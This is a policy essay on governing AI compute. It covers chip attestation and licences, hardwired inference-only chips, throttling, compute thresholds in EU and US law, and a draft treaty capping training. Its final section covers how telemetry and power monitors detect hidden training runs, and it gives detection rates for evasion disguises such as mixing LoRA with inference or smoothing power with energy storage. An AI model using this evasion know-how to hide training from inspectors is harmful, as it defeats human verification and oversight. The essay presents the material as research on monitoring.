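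Secure boot happens inside the machine and gives a distant inspector no evidence, so the inspector also needs attestation. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip adds the fingerprints of the software it has loaded and signs the whole message with its private key. Because the number is new, the owner can't reuse an old answer. The signed message proves that something holding a genuine chip's key reported those fingerprints after the inspector asked.

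The inspector has to trust the manufacturer, which could issue a key to a fake chip. The inspector also has to trust that the chip resists tampering, but researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure enclaves, the protected areas that guard keys and programs. Attestations also provide no information about chips outside the scheme.

### Licences that run out

The authority could also require each chip to have a signed licence, which might last 90 days or 10²¹ operations (about 12 days' work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another. A licence shows that the authority permitted a certain amount of work, but not what the chip did with it. Its main advantage is that the authority can disable stolen or smuggled chips by not renewing their licences. The authority has to trust the chip's clock or counter, and the owner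 has to trust the authority to keep issuing licences.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine such licences with caps on operations, chips that work together only in fixed groups, and chips locked to particular models. They concede that some of these mechanisms aren't ready to deploy, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

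Rules built into a chip are also hard to change later. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who have both directed Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, are among the proponents of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, whose rules could be updated. A second processor would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant case and block work that broke the current rules. Changing the rules could require signatures from several governments, which would suit rival states better than a key held by the US government. But the governments would still have to agree on a rule that separates AI development from other work.

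### Who would approve ordinary software?

The authority has to judge every program submitted to it, so it faces the same problems as code auditors. But it has two advantages over an ordinary auditor: applicants have to explain their programs, and the authority can refuse approval when in doubt.

The volume of work could still be enormous. A scientist may change a simulation and rerun it many times a day, and every change produces a new fingerprint. If 100,000 people each ran five new versions a day and each version took an hour to review, the authority would need 62,500 reviewers working eight-hour days. It could use an automatic checker instead, but a developer would then only have to fool the checker. It could also let trusted organisations sign their own code, which is quick but means relying on their honesty.

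The burden depends on which chips the rule covers. In an online exchange involving Nick Tarleton about letting AI chips that cost over $1,000 run only signed code, one participant couldn't see how this would meaningfully change anyone's life, while the other had thought of it as more invasive. Gamers might hardly notice the rule, because game studios could get their games signed, but a student who had just written a first GPU program certainly would.

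### The hardwired pause

Governments could avoid most of this by changing only the AI chips and leaving ordinary software on ordinary processors. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training new ones, and governments could also restrict them to models that had passed a safety standard. Holliday suggests the pause might last ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so.

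Holliday says the new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. This may not work, because training's backward pass, like inference, is mostly matrix multiplication. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, today's GPUs have the computing power, memory and networking for both training and inference. A chip designed for inference may train models slowly, but a regulator would want to know how slowly, and whether engineers could make up for it by using more chips.

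The most convincing design builds the weights into the circuit. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a chip from Taalas, a Toronto startup, that permanently contains a Meta model with 8 billion weights, so nobody can retrain the model on that chip. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. AMD has since bought Taalas, according to a news report cited in the paper. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips.

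Such chips aren't very attractive today because companies replace their leading models so often. A pause would largely remove that drawback, as Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint, but it would also leave people with the same models for years. If users discovered that an approved model would help with cyberattacks, its maker could add filters around it but couldn't correct weights fixed in silicon. Including a small set of adjustable weights on the chip would make corrections possible but would also permit some training.

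Governments would be controlling an unusually concentrated industry. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used in leading accelerators, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. According to *Hardwired*, the Taalas chip needs neither, so a government could restrict the memory and packaging without stopping production of similar chips, although this would harm some hardware unrelated to AI.

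Companies have already built chips mainly for inference. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Google's first AI chip delivered 30 times the performance per watt of the GPUs of its day for inference. When Google announced it in May 2016, work on a second chip, for training, was well underway. A company that makes inference chips may therefore have much of the expertise needed to make training chips, and could use it if a pause broke down.

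### What happens to existing chips?

Under the plan, governments would also register the training-capable chips already in data centres, verify that they aren't training models, and phase them out as inference-only chips arrive. The *Mint* article suggests keeping some in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for declared, transparent work.

Fithian expects registration to go well because businesses that buy millions of dollars' worth of computers declare them to save tax. Krueger, who co-wrote the working paper and campaigns for a pause, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that the team's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) is more cautious, and says that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

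Anthropic has raised a more general doubt about detection, warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Fithian replies that the relevant training runs are huge. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A copy of that project would probably attract attention now, but it would become easier to hide as training became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a job that once took 100,000 chips would take about 100 after ten years. Efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

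The three writers in *Mint* accept that a pause of a decade or more depends partly on efficiency gains. They also worry that the census of chips might be incomplete, that chip factories would need strict monitoring, and that the two governments might lose patience. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In its calculations, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable through month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules cooperation out from the start. A hardwired pause would help with the problem of growing computing power because the new chips couldn't contribute much to training.

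Stopping training also doesn't stop people from misusing the models they already have. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if dangerous systems already exist, governments would need to focus on inference instead. The approved models could also do AI research. Holliday is right that they couldn't train their successors on inference-only chips, but they could, for example, design better training methods for use after the pause. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), preventing this would require inspectors to monitor what people ask capable models to do.

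### Slowing chips down

A chip could run AI slowly instead of refusing to run it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) designed four controls that limit how quickly a GPU's cores get data. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the cores share, and the fourth acts on smaller memories inside the cores. The table shows how much the main matrix multiplications slow down when each control cuts its resource to one-eighth or multiplies the delay by eight.

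| Control | Loss while reading a prompt | Loss while writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to memory inside the cores | 63% | 17% |

The two stages respond differently because a model processes many prompt tokens together and reuses the same numbers, so it needs a large cache. It generates its answer one token at a time, with less calculation to do while it waits for data. An operator who wanted to slow both stages would therefore use at least two controls.

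Ma and Forzani also tested six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics programs. These generally slowed down much less than the AI, although one physics simulation slowed noticeably when it lost access to memory inside the cores. Switching off whole cores slowed down nearly everything. The tests used a simulated A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, and covered inference but not training. The controls slow programs according to how they use memory, whatever their purpose, so a weather model that multiplies large matrices might slow down as much as a chatbot.

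The controls don't detect AI. Ma and Forzani intended them for emergencies in which another system or a trusted authority identifies a model as dangerous and sends a signal that the chip can authenticate. An expired licence could also trigger them. But a chip that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long to do a job, so a developer could still train a model by waiting longer or using five times as many chips.

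### Nvidia's limit on mining

The closest precedent comes from 2021, when Nvidia tried to make its graphics cards worse at one legal task, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners, who ran a calculation repeatedly in the hope of earning coins, were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia designed the GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, to recognise this calculation and do it at about half speed, while running games normally.

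Within three weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on some machines. The company introduced a revised limit in May. By August, miners had recovered about 70% of the cards' full speed, and in May 2022 they reached full speed on most of the restricted models. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so Nvidia no longer had a reason to restrict it.

In one respect, Nvidia had an easier task than an AI regulator would, because Ethereum miners all had to do the same published calculation or the network would reject their results. AI developers can change their methods, so a limiter that recognises today's training programs might miss next year's. Even a brief failure would also matter more. Nvidia could fix its mistake in the next card, but a company that trained a forbidden model while a limiter wasn't working would keep the weights.

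On the other hand, no law or inspectors enforced Nvidia's restriction. Thousands of miners could legally use the same workaround at home, whereas inspectors can visit a company with 100,000 chips in one place, and courts can punish its managers. Nvidia's cards were also still fully capable of mining, so miners only had to get around the restriction. Software cannot retrain weights that are built into a chip's circuit.

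### The price of permission

People value general-purpose computers because these machines can do things the manufacturer never thought of. Scientists found uses for graphics chips, for example, partly because nobody had to approve each program first. If chips ran only approved programs, large companies could hire people to handle the paperwork, but a scientist with a new idea might give up. The hardwired pause would not restrict ordinary processors, but scientists who need accelerators would depend on older chips or a place in one of the preserves.

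Requiring approval would be particularly awkward for open-source software, whose licences let people modify and share it. In the 2000s the company TiVo sold video recorders that ran Linux but would not run modified versions of it. The Free Software Foundation objected and added a rule against this to the 2007 version of its main licence. Companies that sell consumer products containing software under that licence generally have to give buyers whatever they need to install modified versions, which can include signing keys. A law that allowed only officially signed code on consumer graphics cards could force those companies to stop using the software.

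Whoever controls the signing key could also use it for purposes unrelated to AI safety. A government could refuse to approve encrypted messaging software or let a foreign hospital's licences expire during a trade dispute. The *Mint* article warns that companies whose models are on the approved list could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it, since nobody could train a competing model during the pause.

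Krueger thinks leaving the chips alone could also threaten liberty. An earlier essay, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, argues that as training gets cheaper, governments will find it harder to rule out secret projects and will be tempted to spy on people who have computers. Fewer training-capable chips might therefore mean less surveillance. Governments could also limit abuse by publishing every approval and requiring several countries to sign it. But if each country had a veto, any of them could block another's software updates for its own reasons.

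## Can a limit on computing power draw the line?

Governments can limit computing power instead of approving programs one at a time. With a compute threshold, a regulator only needs to know roughly how many operations went into training a model, and doesn't have to read any code. The leading language models take far more operations to train than almost any other model a company might train, and engineers can estimate the number before they start.

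### Counting the operations

The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. To train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, a developer therefore needs about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

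An inspector can check this against the hardware. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, the job would take 18 days. A company that declared this model but kept the chips busy for two months would have to explain the extra time.

For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N in the formula should count only the weights used, because the computer skips the others. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With N as 37 billion, the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion weights would raise it to 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model over a legal threshold that it is well below.

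### The supercomputer problem

The number of operations a computer performs doesn't show whether it is running AI. A few existing scientific supercomputers do 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If a law capped each computer at 10²⁵ operations a year, these machines would have to shut down in late April, even if they had only simulated the climate.

A compute threshold therefore needs a second test. The law can count only operations that train a model, which tests purpose, or it can apply only to certain hardware, such as large clusters of AI chips. The hardware test is weaker because many scientists use the same chips.

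The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) combine a compute threshold with a test of what the model can produce. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is outside the definition because it can't do any of these. A speech transcriber trained with the same amount of compute generates text, but the Commission excludes it too if transcription is all it does well.

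So someone still has to judge what a model is for, which is also what made AI hard to define. But with a threshold, the regulator has to classify only the few projects that exceed it, instead of millions of programs.

### The thresholds in law

The table gives the main American and European thresholds as of December 2026, including one that is no longer in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it triggers | What counts |
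|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, plus the output test | In force since August 2025 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Training compute |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force since August 2025 | Notice to the Commission, risk evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity | All training, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data |
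| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Rescinded in January 2025 | Notice to the government and the results of safety tests | Operations used in training |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from large companies | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
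| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement from large companies | Same as California |

The two EU thresholds are only starting points. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model that reaches the higher one is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it is that capable. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the higher threshold or of expecting it to, even if they are still planning the training run.

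Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York copied its definition almost word for word from California. In both states, a "large" developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both states also count later training toward the original total, so a company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning crosses the threshold.

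The EU has a separate compute threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP of extra training. A hospital that tunes a chatbot on its own leaflets would use far less, so it would not normally take on those duties.

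None of these laws bans training above a certain size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest. It forbids large developers from developing a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a US Treasury rule that uses a compute threshold to prohibit investment rather than training. The rule took effect in January 2025 and bars certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

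The thresholds are partly guesswork. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models. The Commission raised this to 10²³ after deciding that some of its smaller examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which the law wasn't really meant for. That is a sensible reason to move a reporting threshold, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

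### Thresholds as a first filter

In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) defends thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny, not as a complete test of risk. He later developed the argument with Leonie Koessler, another AI governance researcher.

The basic reason to use training compute as the threshold is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Developers also know in advance how much compute they will use, so a regulator can ask a company for its planned number of operations and require it to have protections in place against theft of the weights before training starts.

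Heim also argues that the measure is hard to game. A company could make its model do badly on a test without making it less useful to customers, but if it cuts training compute and keeps its methods the same, the model will generally be worse. Cloud companies can also check how much computing a customer used without looking at the customer's data or model.

Another advantage is that thresholds mostly spare people with small budgets. Suppose an H100 costs $1.80 an hour to rent, which Heim considers optimistic, and runs at 40% of its top speed. A university group could then afford to train a model with 10²³ operations, for about $126,000, but not with 10²⁶, which would cost about $126 million.

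When Heim wrote this in April 2024, no publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ operations. If Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, its chips would have passed that number in about a month, even if they were no faster than H100s.

A compute threshold that covers a harmless model does less harm if it triggers a safety test than if it triggers a ban. The test takes some of the developer's time and money, but the ban prevents anyone from having the model. A dangerous model below the threshold escapes either rule, though the EU can still designate it as posing a systemic risk if somebody notices it.

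### What the count misses

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, think dangerous models will increasingly fall below the thresholds because developers keep finding ways to train with less computation. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable transformers when trained on less than a sixth as many tokens.

Their other main concern is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company uses a model that applies 200 billion weights per token to write 5 trillion tokens of text for training a new model with 8 billion weights. Training the new model takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing the text requires only forward passes, at two operations per weight for each token, but takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the first model is much larger. More than 80%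 of the computation in this example is therefore inference by the old model.

Whether that work counts depends on the law. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, while the California and New York definitions don't mention it. New York's original bill covered some models distilled from frontier models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The EU's counting method wouldn't matter much in this example, since the two stages together total only 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

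Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights attempts a million problems 64 times each, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those attempts takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer then trains on the best eighth of them, the updates take another 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow this if it counted only the updates and forbid it if it also counted the attempts.

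Drafters can solve this problem by counting both, but computation after training is harder to count. Since OpenAI released its o-series models in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models write long chains of reasoning first. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it writes 100,000 tokens before it answers, it uses 100 times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total stays the same.

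A government could also limit the computing power used for inference, but the total used is a poor measure of danger. A chatbot that gives a billion short answers a day would use 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days, mostly on harmless requests such as recipes and emails.

Thresholds may even encourage research that undermines them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect some developers to turn to methods that need fewer operations, purely to avoid regulation. They treat this as an unintended effect on innovation. It would be a more serious problem for a government trying to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, because every improvement would also reduce the computing power everyone else needs to achieve it.

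### A draft treaty with a cap

The most detailed proposal for a compute ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

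The draft, published in November 2025, divides training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an official whitelist.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

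The draft bans any further training run above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so the drafters don't think anyone could stop people from using them, but they think governments could prevent large modifications.

The draft also addresses a loophole in simply counting operations. Developers can do more operations a second by using less precise numbers, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit. Under the draft, inspectors would use the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers wouldn't reduce the total.

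The limit on operations comes with a limit on chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do a week's worth of training without breaking any rule, but would need a lot of patience to reach the ban. (Spreading a run across several such clusters would also break the agreement, if anyone noticed.)

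Smaller clusters are harder to find. The drafters think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce.

These rules would affect ordinary computing, though less than a scheme in which chips run only approved programs. The draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer. A weather service could keep making forecasts, since forecasting doesn't count as training, but it would have to register its machine and accept monitoring. If inspectors couldn't confirm what a cluster was doing, its AI hardware would have to be switched off.

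The thresholds are deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3 again, at around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They would rather limit capability than compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

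### How fast would the cap wear out?

Even a low cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ ÷ g³ FLOP in three years. The table shows the results for three published estimates of g. The last column uses the drafters' assumptions about how fast 16 H100s can train.

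| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 34 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 49 minutes |

The 3-fold estimate, which the draft treaty uses, is the most careful of the three. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14 months. Over three years, that range means a total gain of anywhere from 6-fold to about 150-fold.

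Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, arrived at roughly 6-fold in 2025 by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The result depends on which benchmarks they included and on outside estimates of training compute, which they needed because many companies no longer publish the real numbers.

Scher made the 60-fold estimate in a December 2025 blog post about models released since 2023. Unlike Ho's figure, it includes improvements made after the first stage of training, such as reinforcement learning. Scher warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. Another way of averaging the same data gave a 16-fold estimate.

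Extending a 60-fold rate for three years would be rash, because it implies that half a million dollars' worth of chips could match one of today's large training runs in about an hour. Some of the recent gains probably also came from training small models on the outputs of big ones, and those gains would shrink if nobody were allowed to train better big models. But even a 3-fold gain would be a serious problem for a treaty meant to last for decades.

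Whether a compute threshold needs to fall as algorithms improve depends on its purpose. A government that wants to monitor the leading companies can keep the threshold fixed, because those companies are using more and more compute and will continue to cross it. Heim says it isn't obvious that regulators need to adjust thresholds for better algorithms. A treaty meant to prevent a particular capability has to lower its limit each time the compute needed for that capability falls.

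The draft allows for this by letting its technical body lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, and for longer if neither the United States nor China objects. But at a 3-fold yearly gain, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years to give the same protection. Governments would then be monitoring individual chips, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

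### Banning the research as well

They conclude that a cap on training works only if governments also restrict research into better algorithms, partly because algorithms improve steadily and sometimes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and a jump like that might come with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that doesn't need large amounts of computation, which a cap wouldn't cover.

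The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways to train models outside monitored facilities, AI methods other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the research.

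If efficiency triples every year, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. If such a ban slowed the gain to 1.2-fold a year, the requirement would fall only about sixfold, and inspectors could keep looking for large clusters.

Verifying it would be much more intrusive than counting chips. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They suggest that inspectors interview these people, track where they live and work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects look suspicious. United States rules on nuclear secrets offer some precedent, since they can cover information that private researchers discover on their own. The drafters point out that American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

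The ban would also require the kind of judgement about software that a compute limit was supposed to avoid. The draft encourages AI research for climate modelling, but a method that trains climate models with half the computation might do the same for language models. Inspectors would also have to read training code to check that it used only techniques on the whitelist. The developer would help them, because it couldn't start training without their approval. But a researcher could devise a better algorithm without applying for permission, and the algorithm might be short enough to fit on a single page.

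Like the hardwired pause, the compute cap wouldn't stop existing models from doing AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. Less than a year later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said their companies might be close to automating AI research. A treaty signed now might have to control inference as well, which the drafters acknowledge would be more invasive than controlling training.

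## Can monitors recognise AI training as it runs?

A cap on training is only useful if inspectors can tell when a company is training. Under the draft treaty, a company could keep answering customers' questions with its existing models but couldn't train a bigger one, and both jobs can run on the same chips in the same building. Inspectors could try to tell the jobs apart by measuring things like power use and network traffic, without looking at the company's code, data or weights, a method called workload classification. It works well in small tests, but none of the physical tests below used more than eight chips at once, and a leading developer may use 100,000.

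### What training looks like from outside

Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text because it adds a backward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). (Rahman works at the institute that drafted the treaty.) A company can spread the extra work over more time but can't avoid it. However, heavy use alone doesn't reveal training, because a chatbot reading long prompts also keeps a chip busy. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running models without training them, and in 35% of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the same range as in training. A monitor therefore has to look at how the measurements change over time.

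The optimiser update, which has no equivalent in inference, does relatively little arithmetic on each weight, so the chip spends most of this step waiting for its memory and its power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this step makes training stand out more than anything else.

Large training runs also produce a lot of network traffic. Developers usually run many copies of the model on separate groups of machines, each working on different text. After every step, the copies have to combine the slopes they have calculated, called gradients. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradients take up 1.3 terabytes, and each group has to send and receive that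 much at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 130 gigabytes a second in each direction.

Copies of a model that serve customers don't need to exchange data with each other, because one customer's answer doesn't depend on another's. A group of 72 GPUs, each generating 10,000 tokens a second, needs to send out only about 1.4 megabytes of text a second, roughly 100,000 times less than in training.

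### Nine counters on the chip

Nvidia's GPUs already report nine measurements, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, which a program can read once a second without noticeably slowing the chip. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. (The monitor is itself a product of machine learning, so a carelessly worded ban on AI would prohibit it.)

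The classifier was right 98.2% of the time when given 30 seconds of readings from a run it hadn't been trained on. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified at least 99.4% of ordinary work correctly.

The two researchers then tried to evade their own classifier. Over five rounds, they designed 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier on each new batch. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family out of its training at a time and measured its accuracy on that family. The average was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs.

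The classifier did worst against the disguises that exploited knowledge of it. It detected 87% of these when the company was retraining the whole model, but only 43% when the company used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA is a way to adjust an existing model and would be an unlikely way to build a much more powerful one. This gap therefore matters less to a government that fears new frontier models than to one that wants to prevent all retraining.

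After the classifier was given examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used that disguise. This is only partly reassuring, because a company with a successful disguise is unlikely to send the regulator any examples.

### What if the operator controls the readings?

A company that owns the chips could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume the chips would sign their readings to prevent this, but current GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They looked for tests that would work even if the operator had tampered with both the GPU and the computer it is plugged into.

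In most of these tests, the inspector sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. In another test, the inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that uses it. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a large model, the calculation takes more than a third of a second longer. Running a model with 72 billion weights on the same chip caused a visible delay.

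These tests can show that a GPU is busy, but not that it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside models that were answering questions, and didn't measure how often the tests give the wrong result. The memory test might be useful during a pause to confirm that chips the owner has declared idle are idle. It is less suitable for chips that serve customers, because it takes up most of the memory the models need.

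### A probe on the power cable

Inspectors could instead bring their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single H200, a newer Nvidia data-centre GPU, and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a random forest classifier to sort them into training, inference and everything else. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. With 1/256 as many measurements per second, it was still about 95% accurate, so inspectors might be able to use cheaper equipment.

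Another 680 recordings covered four kinds of disguised training. The table shows the share of training speed that the company loses with each disguise compared with ordinary retraining of the whole model, measured on four models. The detection rates are for a classifier trained on the other three disguises but not the one being tested, and the ranges reflect uncertainty across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Training speed lost | Detected |
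|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimiser update | 28–56% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 39–42% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–56% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 34–69% | 48–88% |

At the top of that range, a company would need more than three times as long to train on the same amount of text. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate for the last disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the momentary drop in power during the optimiser update. But they designed the rule after seeing where the classifier struggled, so we can't infer from this result how well they would detect a new disguise.

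### A meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on every cable would take a lot of equipment in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. A single meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install and guard. Such a meter might detect training because the chips use more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients, in a cycle of about a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate.

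All the evidence comes from simulated data. The method detects a repeating pattern in power use rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it. Enough energy storage between the chips and the meter would erase the signal, and data centres already have an innocent reason to smooth their power use, to avoid disturbing the electricity grid.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. In small training experiments, a model trained this way needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same performance.

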